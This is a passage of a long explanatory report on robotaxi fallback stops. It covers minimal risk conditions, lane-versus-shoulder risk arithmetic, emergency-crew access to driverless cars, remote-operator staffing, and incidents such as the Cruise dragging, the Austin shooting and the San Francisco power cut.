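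A minimal risk condition is minimal only relative to the vehicle's other options at that moment, so it may still be dangerous. A *safe state* must meet the fixed standard that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte and colleagues (2021) point out that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted level. They also found that a draft of ISO 21448 equated the two terms, while ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. A manufacturer that followed the draft could call any completed stop safe, wherever it left the passengers.

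*Failure mitigation*, such as stopping in the lane, is for a vehicle whose driving system has failed too badly to perform the fallback. But a working driving system may also choose to stop in its lane, and a driver coming up behind could not tell the difference. An interim engineering paper, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), classifies such stops by what is still working:

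| Why the vehicle stops in its lane | State of the driving system | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| An axle breaks | Still in command | Minimal risk condition |
| Several sensors contradict one another | Still in command | Minimal risk condition |
| A swarm of insects disables several sensors at once | Incapacitated | Failure mitigation |
| The backup power runs out after the main supply fails | Incapacitated | Failure mitigation |
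| A passenger presses an emergency stop | Working | Neither, because the stop is not a fallback |

The second and third rows seem hard to distinguish, because in both the system no longer has a reliable picture of the road. Whether it counts as "incapacitated" depends on how its makers designed it.

### Attainable and expected stops

Under J3016, the minimal risk condition varies with the type and extent of the failure. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2022, argued that this makes the term ambiguous, because it can mean either the best stop a particular driving system can achieve or the stop people are entitled to expect from it. He proposed calling these the *attainable* and the *expected* minimal risk condition.

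Smith's examples all end with a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane. In one, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and in another, a blizzard blocks a narrow road. No driving system could reach the shoulder in either case, so stopping in the lane is attainable and expected. In the last example, the vehicle hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The rest of the car works, but the system cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane. That may be the best remaining option, but the expected stop was still on the shoulder, so he concludes that the driving system has failed.

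Smith argues that Level 4 means very little without this distinction. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition unaided, but if that condition is wherever the system is able to stop, every system that can stop reaches it. A crude system that always halts in its lane would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. Smith therefore sets a minimum standard that the vehicle should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system, prevents it. A manufacturer does not lower this standard by leaving out the backup power supply.

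Smith does not think that every such failure deserves blame, and he admits that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. He asks, for example, whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system, and whether the answer changes for a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. This ambiguity is a problem for purpose-built robotaxis, because the maker could excuse a stop in the lane by classifying a failed component as part of the vehicle rather than the driving system.

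Even so, the distinction helps decide who should answer for a bad stop. After the deer strike, the software may have chosen well among the options that remained. The engineers who decided how many spare sensors to fit and where to put them should answer for whether it had enough options.

### The UN's mitigated risk condition

The UN regulation on driving systems uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as adopted in June 2026. According to its summary of the amendments, the drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table in May 2026. "Mitigated" is more modest because it implies only that the stop has reduced the risk, not that it has reduced the risk as much as any other stop would have.

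The new term does not settle Smith's question. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance to the regulation. According to that guidance, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. Stopping in the lane is Smith's last resort, and most passengers would choose the parking spot.

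SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed firmer wording, under which every type of feature covered by the regulation must aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving its operating limits. Four days later, another proposal recommended leaving out an explanation of how the fallback might differ between types of feature, because the working group had not fully explored the matter. The drafters removed a paragraph from the guidance for that reason.

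The reporting rule has a related gap. Manufacturers must report when a driving system fails to achieve a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In April 2026, SAE's proposal *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* noted that the text did not require a report when a vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. The regulation does not define "unsafe place".

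Those remarks concern the draft. If the adopted text works the same way, a robotaxi that waits for 20 minutes just past a blind bend complies with the rule, and its maker does not have to report the stop under this heading. Zoox's US exemption is stricter here because it requires the company to report inappropriate stops.

### How a driving system ranks the options

A vehicle in trouble on a fast road can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the road at the next exit, or continue slowly to somewhere better, such as a car park. The further it goes, the better the stopping place usually is, but the longer it drives with something wrong.

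The simplest way to choose where to stop is to work down a fixed list. In the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's version, a vehicle with enough working backup components finishes its trip, perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads. If it cannot, it parks outside the traffic lanes or, failing that, makes a controlled stop in its path.

The list needs exceptions. Suppose the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic and the vehicle starts edging towards the side of the road on its reserve battery. If the battery runs out before it gets there, the vehicle can no longer stop under control, so it should stop trying to reach the shoulder and halt while it still has power. The Consortium asked standards bodies to define when a system should stop trying to park. It also wanted every vehicle to keep enough power to brake to a halt from its top speed, and to be able to stay stationary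 without power.

The right choice also depends on the fault and the vehicle. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body, describes a car with a minor sensor fault pulling onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar that might halt immediately. The shuttle cannot detect what is ahead, but at low speed it can stop almost at once.

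International standards cover the crude ways of stopping more fully than the good ones. The catalogue entry for ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) lists two basic manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in the lane. The part that covers stopping on the shoulder was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* also finds that current standards do not cover the variety of real situations, and considers using the event that triggered the stop to help select the manoeuvre.

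Instead of following a list, the driving system could estimate the risk of each option when the problem arises:

1. Discard every option that the vehicle cannot reach with the equipment that still works.
2. Estimate the probability of a collision on the way to each remaining place.
3. Estimate the probability of a collision for each minute the vehicle stands there, and multiply it by the expected wait.
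4. Add the two and choose the place with the lowest total.

A vehicle that assesses current conditions when choosing where to stop can account for a shoulder full of debris, which it would miss if it followed a fixed list of stopping places. But this method relies on a damaged system to estimate how well it can still drive.

### A lane or a shoulder

Suppose a robotaxi must choose between stopping in its lane and pulling onto the shoulder, and help is 20 minutes away. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and all collisions are assumed to be equally severe.

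collision risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute × minutes waiting)

| | Stop in lane | Pull onto shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Each minute of waiting | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| Total for 20 minutes | 0.00041 | 0.00012 |

Pulling over is ten times as risky as braking in the lane, because the vehicle has to cross other traffic. But waiting 20 minutes in a live lane adds so much risk that the total for stopping on the shoulder is less than a third of the total for stopping in the lane. The shoulder remains the better choice until the risk of pulling over passes about 0.00039, almost four times the figure in the table. The risk might be that high if the vehicle had lost the sensors on the side it needed to move towards.

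A faster human response can reverse the result:

| Wait for help | Stop in lane | Pull onto shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.00005 | 0.00010 |
| 5 minutes | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| 20 minutes | 0.00041 | 0.00012 |
| 60 minutes | 0.00121 | 0.00016 |

The options are equal when help takes a little under five minutes to arrive. If help arrives sooner, it is better for the vehicle to stay in its lane. Help means someone who can get the vehicle out of danger, so a remote operator who answers in ten seconds but can only send for a tow truck does not shorten the wait.

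The driving system cannot determine from its sensors how long an operator will take to move the vehicle, so the company has to supply an estimate. The people who plan staffing therefore have some influence over where vehicles stop. If the company estimates two minutes but an operator takes half an hour on a busy night, the vehicle will have stopped in the lane because of a wrong estimate.

The vehicle can also stop in its lane first and pull over later, which can be worthwhile if the wait makes the move much safer. Suppose the sensor failure has raised the risk of pulling over to 0.0004. Pulling over immediately then has a total risk of 0.00042, slightly worse than staying in the lane. If an operator could check the camera images after two minutes and guide the vehicle across at the original risk of 0.0001, the total would fall to about 0.00017, including the two minutes in the lane and 18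 minutes on the shoulder.

Collisions are not equally severe. A lorry hitting a stationary robotaxi at motorway speed will probably do more harm than a scrape while the robotaxi pulls over. If collisions during the wait were three times as harmful as those during the manoeuvre, the shoulder would become the better choice after about a minute and a half. Real probabilities are also much harder to obtain than these. Kröger and Brettin rank similar options in a diagram, but warn that their ordering is illustrative and might change with meaningful figures.

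### Moving again after the stop

Once the vehicle has stopped, somebody has to decide whether it should stay, rejoin the traffic or move to a better place. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved before the vehicle resumes. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the vehicle away, somebody at the scene has to drive it, so a vehicle without a steering wheel would need a plug-in controller.

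A remote operator has a strong reason to move a vehicle that has stopped in a motorway lane. But the connection may drop halfway to the shoulder, or the fault may make the vehicle swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse. Drivers who have been steering round it may also not expect it to move.

If a vehicle stopped on a motorway shoulder because of rain, its driving system may be able to continue once the rain ends. But the vehicle would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic, so an operator could reasonably leave it there. On a city street, the speed difference between a stopped vehicle and moving traffic is smaller and drivers are more used to passing stopped cars, so the operator can usually take time to arrange a repair.

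Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by keeping vehicles off roads where a stop would leave them in an unacceptable position, even if the driving system can drive there. Applied strictly, this could exclude many bridges and tunnels without a shoulder, where ordinary cars also sometimes break down. It seems better to consider how often a vehicle would have to stop there.

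*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar et al., 2021) argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different faults. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary of the paper, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often it happens, how risky the position is and how readily somebody can resolve it. Stopping on a bridge without a shoulder might therefore be acceptable for a vehicle that very rarely fails and has a recovery crew nearby, but not for one that stops there every week.

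Kröger and Brettin also asked a series of yes-or-no questions about five of the causes on their list to work out what could follow from each. In most cases the vehicle could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of its design or traffic rules. The exercise concerned private cars and consisted of two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, so it shows possible failures but not how often they would occur.

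### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck the same person. The driving system misclassified the impact and pulled over without waiting for Cruise's operations centre to reply, dragging the trapped pedestrian along the road. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging at first.

Pulling over is often the right response to a crash. After a minor collision between two cars in a busy lane, the comparison above would favour moving to the shoulder if help were 20 minutes away. In San Francisco, the same comparison would have led to the wrong choice because the system had no information that moving the car would injure somebody.

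Under the invented figures, pulling over stops being the better choice when its risk passes 0.00039. Traffic accounts for 0.0001 of that, so the vehicle should stay where it is if the chance that somebody is underneath is higher than the remaining 0.00029, or about 1 in 3,400. After hitting a pedestrian, no driving system could sensibly put the chance that low unless it had located the person somewhere else. Dragging a person is also far worse than most collisions, so the true threshold should be lower still.

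After a crash that may have involved a person outside the vehicle, the driving system's assessment alone should therefore not be enough to set the vehicle moving. The vehicle should stay where it is until somebody has established where that person is. Anyone involved, including the driving system, should be able to keep it stationary.

A remote operator could sometimes give the confirmation, as in the Santa Monica collision, where the student had already walked to the kerb. But if the operator's screen shows nobody, the person may have walked away or may be under the vehicle, possibly outside the cameras' view. An empty picture should therefore not count as confirmation, and somebody at the scene would need to look.

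The rule would not help if the driving system failed to detect that a person might be involved, and a system that has misclassified the impact may also make that error. Engineers could have cruder evidence trigger the rule, such as any unexplained jolt soon after the vehicle was tracking a pedestrian nearby, but the vehicle would then sometimes wait in the road after hitting a pothole.

Waiting also carries risks. Traffic may hit the stationary vehicle, and its passengers may be hurt or frightened. If the vehicle is on a level crossing with a train approaching, staying could kill everyone, including anybody trapped underneath it. But the case for staying put is probably clearest on a city street where other drivers can see and avoid a stopped car.

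### Stops that block other people

All the calculations so far count only collisions. A vehicle that used them might stop on the forecourt of a fire station, which is off the road and has little passing traffic. J3016 does not rule this out, because its definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a crash. BSI's 2022 version of the British definition referred to "a collision or other loss", which could include harm caused by delaying a fire engine.

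Tandon and colleagues describe the safe stop as based on the idea that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to hit anything. They object that this relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses, light rail and streetcars. The same year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once, clustered in narrow streets in the city's North Beach neighbourhood, and could not clear the road. Others obstructed traffic during a power cut, and in 2026 one reportedly blocked an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin.

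A driving system could include such harm in its ranking by adding a penalty for blocking a tram line or a hospital entrance. These places are easy to mark on a map, but an ambulance that will need the lane in five minutes is much harder to allow for. To leave a gap for it, the system might have to stop where the risk of collision is slightly higher.

Tandon and colleagues' table of 11 public incidents shows that stopping can cause serious trouble, but not how often it does. Five entries come from a single hearing, and one concerns a delivery robot that held up a fire engine. In four others, including the Cruise collision, a vehicle moved when it should have stayed still or kept away. People are also more likely to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance than one that waits at the kerb. The table does not give the total number of trips or stops, so it cannot show whether robotaxis block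 roads more often than broken-down cars do, or whether they are improving.

To calculate a rate, a regulator would need a record of every such stop, including its place and duration, along with the distance the fleet had driven. Under the UN rule as SAE interpreted it in April, manufacturers would not have to report a stop merely because the place was unsafe.

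## Passengers, police and fire crews at the vehicle

When a robotaxi stops across a street, the passenger inside and the police officer beside it are often the people most eager to move it. The passenger paid for the trip, and the officer may have legal authority to clear the road. Neither can drive a vehicle without a steering wheel, so they need another way to send orders to the driving system or the company that runs it.

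### What passengers can order

A Waymo passenger can end her trip early by tapping "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, the car then finds a safe spot to stop unless she cancels the request.

Tesla's Cybercab has a "Pull Over" option on its touchscreen and in the app, and a physical STOP button on the ceiling. Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) reserves the button for emergencies. When a passenger presses it, the car pulls over at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, rather than stopping immediately, and this may take longer on a highway. The button also ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. In the motorway tunnel described earlier, the car would probably drive out before stopping.

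To stop a Cybercab in its lane, a passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, and the car stops as soon as it safely can. Tesla warns passengers to do this only in imminent danger or if the car doesn't respond to a request to pull over. At high speed, the car might pull over instead, so the door may be open before it reaches the shoulder. Pulling over is a reasonable precaution because a sudden stop on a highway could kill the passenger, but Tesla's guide doesn't give the speed at which the response changes.

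In a Zoox, passengers can open the doors with a touchscreen, ask a remote operator to open them, or pull an emergency release handle. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) advises police to treat the people inside as riders and deal with Zoox's staff instead.

A stop control is little use to a passenger who needs the car to leave. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports on passengers in this position. Waymo's advice was to call 911 or rider support through the app, change the destination, or ask the car to pull over. If a man is standing in front of the car and banging on the bonnet, changing the destination will not get the car past him, and pulling over would keep the passenger there. A taxi driver might reverse away. An alarm that made the driving system look for any clear way out, including in reverse,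 would help the passenger more than a stop button.

The company can also end a trip that the passenger wants to continue. Waymo cut short Sam Schwartz's ride because its operations team had learned of a planned protest, and its support staff suggested he take an Uber or Lyft, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?*

### What an open door does

A Waymo car will not drive itself while any door is open. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) therefore advises emergency crews to open a door, breaking a window if they need to get in at once, and to keep the door open until they have turned the car off or cut its power. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) states that the Cybercab stops driving itself and parks if a door opens and stays open, or if a passenger unbuckles.

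Anyone who can open a door can keep a stationary vehicle where it is, without calling the company or proving who they are. This is useful after a crash, when somebody may be trapped underneath. But a passenger who leaves a door ajar can strand the vehicle in a bus lane, and an officer who opens a door to talk to a passenger prevents the vehicle from moving out of the way until somebody closes the door.

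### How police and fire crews reach the vehicle

Police officers can overrule traffic lights and direct drivers into the wrong lane, and drivers recognise them by their uniforms and gestures. Waymo designs its cars to respond to customary instructions from emergency crews and to detect sirens and flashing lights. If a police car behind a Waymo flashes its lights, the Waymo pulls over and stays there until the traffic stop ends. Waymo staff can lower the windows so the officer can talk to them and confirm that the car may leave. Tesla's plan for the Cybercab, quoted by The Autopian, describes a similar response to a police car following with its lights and sirens on.

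A driving system may misjudge when a traffic stop is over. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over an autonomous vehicle that was driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, it moved forward briefly, then stopped again. Tandon and colleagues conclude that today's vehicles lack robust ways to recognise human authority, so officers have to go through remote staff or take over manually. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), driverless cars in Austin had failed to respond to police officers before the shooting described below.

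If gestures fail, an officer can call the company. Waymo has a 24-hour hotline, and a QR code on the front side windows connects an officer's phone to its staff. All three companies also provide a voice link at the vehicle. Zoox puts it in the doors, and Tesla puts it in the pillars behind the doors. In a Waymo car, pressing a button on the steering wheel places a call, so a vehicle without a wheel would need the button somewhere else.

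Tesla also advises crews who cannot reach the company to "cage" a Cybercab before touching it, by putting obstacles in front of it, behind it and on both sides, where its cameras can see them. The car only has to detect that its way is blocked, so it does not need to recognise a uniform or a gesture. Caging can hold the car in place, but crews cannot use it to move the car out of the road.

Texas requires commercial operators to submit a plan to its Department of Public Safety for dealing with emergency crews, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Because each operator submits its own plan, officers may have to remember a different procedure for each company's vehicles.

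### California's deadlines and the federal call to action

California sets time limits for two of these channels. Its emergency-response rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. A company must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds over a two-way link in the vehicle. Local emergency officials can also electronically order every driverless vehicle out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

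The California DMV's announcement does not make clear whether vehicles must have left within two minutes or the company only has to send the instruction by then. At 40 km/h a vehicle covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could travel several blocks on an open road, but it could not leave if fire engines boxed it in, however quickly the company acted. The rules also require companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override, but the announcement does not explain what that means for a vehicle without a steering wheel.

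There is no comparable federal deadline. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said that human drivers who impede such crews can be fined or jailed. He called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases.

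Morrison asked developers to focus their resources on a fix and promised to schedule meetings by the end of July. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the letter was a call to action, not a binding rule. It named no company and set no performance standard, so developers could not tell how quickly a vehicle must get out of an ambulance's way.

NHTSA can still use its existing enforcement powers. According to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, it has also begun work on national competency standards for driverless vehicles. Rep. Kevin Mullin has introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which his office describes as the first legislation to address the issue directly.

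### The Austin shooting

At about 2 a.m. on a Sunday in March 2026, a gunman killed three people and wounded more than a dozen in a nightlife district of Austin, Texas. A Waymo robotaxi that was picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, with an ambulance behind it. According to Fox News, it repeatedly started and stopped while bystanders shouted at it to go.

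A bystander filmed the scene for almost two minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives approximate timings, which add up as follows:

| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | The car was already blocking the ambulance |
| About 30 seconds | A police officer arrived and scanned the car's QR code to reach Waymo |
| About 1 minute | He got into the front seat |
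| Almost 2 minutes | With Waymo's help, he had disengaged the driving system and driven the car into a parking garage |

Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The officer therefore needed about a minute and a half, and the car had been in the way for at least 30 seconds before he arrived.

Accounts differ on whether the ambulance waited. Axios reported that its crew looked for another route, but an emergency services spokesperson, quoted in Futurism's *Immovable Object*, said the officer moved the car so units could proceed. The service's chief, Robert Luckritz, said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and more than 20 units had responded. He did not believe the delay had affected any patient, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. The same delay could have mattered much more if only one ambulance had been on its way.

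Nobody seems to have disputed the officer's authority to clear the street. But Waymo's protocol requires its staff to authorise manual driving, so in practice he needed the company's permission before he could move the car out of an ambulance's path.

California's rules might not have cleared the street any faster. Even if the call had been answered within the 30-second limit, the officer would still have had to disengage the car and drive it. An order to clear the area would probably have come too late, because companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles out and the first crews arrived in less than one.

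### The same street without a steering wheel

The officer solved the problem by driving the car away with its steering wheel and pedals. In a purpose-built robotaxi, his options would have depended on the make:

| Vehicle | How he could move it | If company staff cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | Drive it, once Waymo authorises manual mode | Move it by any appropriate means, probably damaging sensors |
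| Zoox | Ask an operator to get it moving, or have it towed | Push it with a vehicle's push bumper, which may damage sensors |
| Tesla Cybercab | Use its on-screen controls or push it by hand, with Tesla's help | Hold it still and wait for a tow |

A Zoox might have avoided this problem because it can travel in either direction and would not have needed a U-turn. If it had still stopped across the street, an operator might have suggested a path. If that failed, only Zoox's staff could have disengaged the driving system.

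Towing a Zoox takes much longer than driving a car into a garage. The crew has to chock the wheels, attach straps, put skates under all four tyres and winch the 2,650 kg vehicle onto a flatbed. They need the skates because even Zoox's team at the scene cannot release the parking brake. With an ambulance waiting, the officer's best option would probably have been to push the vehicle aside with a patrol car, even if that dragged the tyres and damaged the sensors.

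A Cybercab has manual controls, but Tesla keeps them locked. According to a passage of Tesla's plan quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, a uniformed officer would have to hold a badge up to a camera on the door pillar, and a Tesla representative could then verify the officer's identity and unlock the controls. The controls appear to be a joystick on the touchscreen. In September 2026, two riders reported that the joystick was displayed when they got in, according to EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026). Neither could move the car, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*.

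The officer could also ask Tesla to help him push the car a very short distance. At a slow walking pace of 1 metre a second, he and a few bystanders could open a five-metre gap in five seconds. But the car must be in neutral and have low-voltage power, and its parking brake comes on if it rolls faster than 5 mph. Pushing works best in a straight line, although Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* quotes an instruction to turn the front tyres by hand if necessary.

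Making the Cybercab safe to approach can make it harder to move. An open door puts it in park, and a complete loss of low-voltage power leaves the brake on. A fire crew that cuts the power first may have to leave the vehicle across the road until a tow truck arrives. If there is no fire and an ambulance is waiting, the crew should try to move the vehicle before cutting the power.

### Real officers and impostors

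Orders that police officers can give quickly are also easy for impostors to give. Somebody in a high-visibility vest could wave a robotaxi into an alley, but a driving system that waited for proof of identity would also delay a real officer directing traffic round a crash. Human drivers face the same problem, though they can notice signs of an impostor, such as trainers or the lack of a police car.

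Phone calls leave more time for checks. Waymo asks callers for their agency and the car's licence plate and location, and its staff may ask for proof of identity before they authorise manual driving. But anyone beside the car can supply the plate and location, so those details mainly help staff find the right vehicle. Tesla's camera check is stronger, but a convincing fake badge might pass it, and a detective without a uniform would fail it.

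Every check also delays real officers. If police made 1,000 genuine requests for each false one, a 30-second check would delay them by more than eight hours in total to stop one impostor. That could be worthwhile if the impostor meant to drive off with a passenger inside, but not if he only wanted the car to pull over.

The checks should therefore depend on what the person asks for. A vehicle can generally stop for anyone, although a robber could take advantage of that. It could also move to a clear kerb on an unverified request, because the driving system would still choose the path and brake for people. Companies should be much stricter about unlocking the doors or handing over the controls, since an impostor could use either to harm a passenger.

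A fake electronic order to clear an area could do the most harm, because one message could redirect a whole fleet. But these orders are also the easiest to secure, because the emergency agency and the company can set up accounts and digital signatures in advance. A police dispatcher could use the same link to confirm an officer's identity at the scene, which would be harder to fake than a badge held up to a camera.

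A physical key can make the call unnecessary. Motional's instructions for Nevada allow emergency crews to switch its car to manual mode with a key if staff are unavailable. A vehicle without a steering wheel could have a similar switch for its joystick, and police and fire stations could hold the keys. Someone would eventually copy a key, but the officer in Austin could have used one to start moving the car without waiting for anyone to answer.

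## When many vehicles need help at once

If every remote operator is busy, a vehicle that needs approval for a manoeuvre has to fall back on its default behaviour. This hardly matters when only one vehicle needs help. In December 2025, however, hundreds of Waymo cars were driving in a part of San Francisco where the traffic lights had gone dark, and some waited at junctions because no operator was free to confirm that they could go.

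### Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Some vehicles are always parked or charging, so each agent probably covers fewer than 43 on the road. But the 70 include the specialists who deal with crashes and the police, and some agents may not answer every type of request. Waymo's fleet has since grown to almost 4,000, and its staff may have grown too.

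Comparable figures are scarce. The other six companies gave no headcount in their replies to Senator Markey, though May Mobility wrote that it employs a "relatively small number" of agents. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). Under the earlier rule, a Chinese company with 3,000 vehicles would have needed about 1,000 operators.

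Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles as proof that the cars are not secretly remote-controlled, which is reasonable. If all the vehicles were running, agents working without a pause could give each one an average of only 84 seconds of attention an hour, too little to drive it. The same limit would apply if they all needed help at once.

### An ordinary hour and a bad one

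Call centres estimate staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. It gives the probability that a caller has to wait when *N* agents are on duty and the incoming calls would keep *A* agents busy on average:

P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

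Suppose all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each sends one help request an hour on average, and an agent takes one minute on average to handle a request. Suppose also that the vehicles send requests independently, any agent can answer any request, and a vehicle stands still until it gets an answer. Waymo has not published its request rate, so these numbers are only illustrative. Its cars also resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies, which would shorten the queue.

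The vehicles send 50 requests a minute, enough to occupy 50 agents. With 70 on duty, the formula gives a probability of about 0.5% that a request has to wait. The wait is typically about three seconds.

Now suppose that something causes each moving vehicle to request help every 15 minutes. At first, the fleet sends 200 requests a minute and the agents clear 70. Waiting vehicles send no new requests, so the request rate falls as more of the fleet stops. The queue stops growing when 1,050 vehicles are still moving, because they send only 70 requests a minute.

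| | One request an hour | One request per 15 minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles moving | About 2,950 | 1,050 |
| Vehicles with an agent | About 50 | 70 |
| Vehicles waiting for an agent | Almost none | 1,880 |
| Average wait | Close to zero | 27 minutes |

When requests become four times as frequent, each vehicle drives for 15 minutes and then stands still for almost 28, so about two-thirds of the fleet is stopped. About 600 vehicles are at a standstill after five minutes, and 1,250 after fifteen. The queue starts to build once vehicles ask for help more often than about every 42 minutes, so the 20 spare agents give the company less room for error than they seem to.

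Each operator still has the formal authority to permit or refuse a manoeuvre, but nobody is exercising it for most of the fleet.

### One cause, many requests

Independent requests are easy to staff for because they rarely bunch together. In the first example, the number of requests in progress varies around 50, usually by about seven either way, so 20 spare agents are nearly always enough. Waymo plans its staffing using projections by city, time of day and mileage, which should work well for rush hours and Saturday nights.

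A power cut causes many vehicles to request help at the same time. If 500 extra requests arrive at once while the usual 50 a minute continue, only the equivalent of 20 agents is left to handle the backlog, which takes 25 minutes to clear. Those 500 requests would barely change the average load over a whole day.

In a more extreme example, Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself, needed help once every 397 hours and took five minutes of an operator's time on each occasion. But if a government locked down Boston by closing its roads on digital maps, the 147,000 vehicles on the road there might all need a remote driver at once, almost eight for each operator in the country. The 397-hour figure is based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, which is a poor guide to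 how often today's robotaxis ask for help. A better figure would change the number of operators, but there would still be too few in a lockdown because the usual rate of requests would no longer apply.

One kind of remote assistance is designed to send requests in batches. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study a system in which a vehicle approaching an uncertain situation sends its data in advance, software simulates several ways the scene might develop, and a different operator responds to each simulation. One vehicle can therefore occupy many operators at once. They conclude that a remote centre would still be much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. But each batch comes from a single vehicle, so the result does not show how many operators a company would need when hundreds of vehicles ask for help at the same time.

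### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. Waymo told the regulator that the cars then "wait until their requests are addressed", so the agent was giving permission rather than advice.

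The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency dispatch records. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo detected some dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic |
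| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and answers slowed |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out for a call near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff asked Waymo's hotline to have the car moved |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff called again about the same car; Waymo suspended its service at about this time |
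| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received the largest number of reports about stopped vehicles |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine headed to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area.

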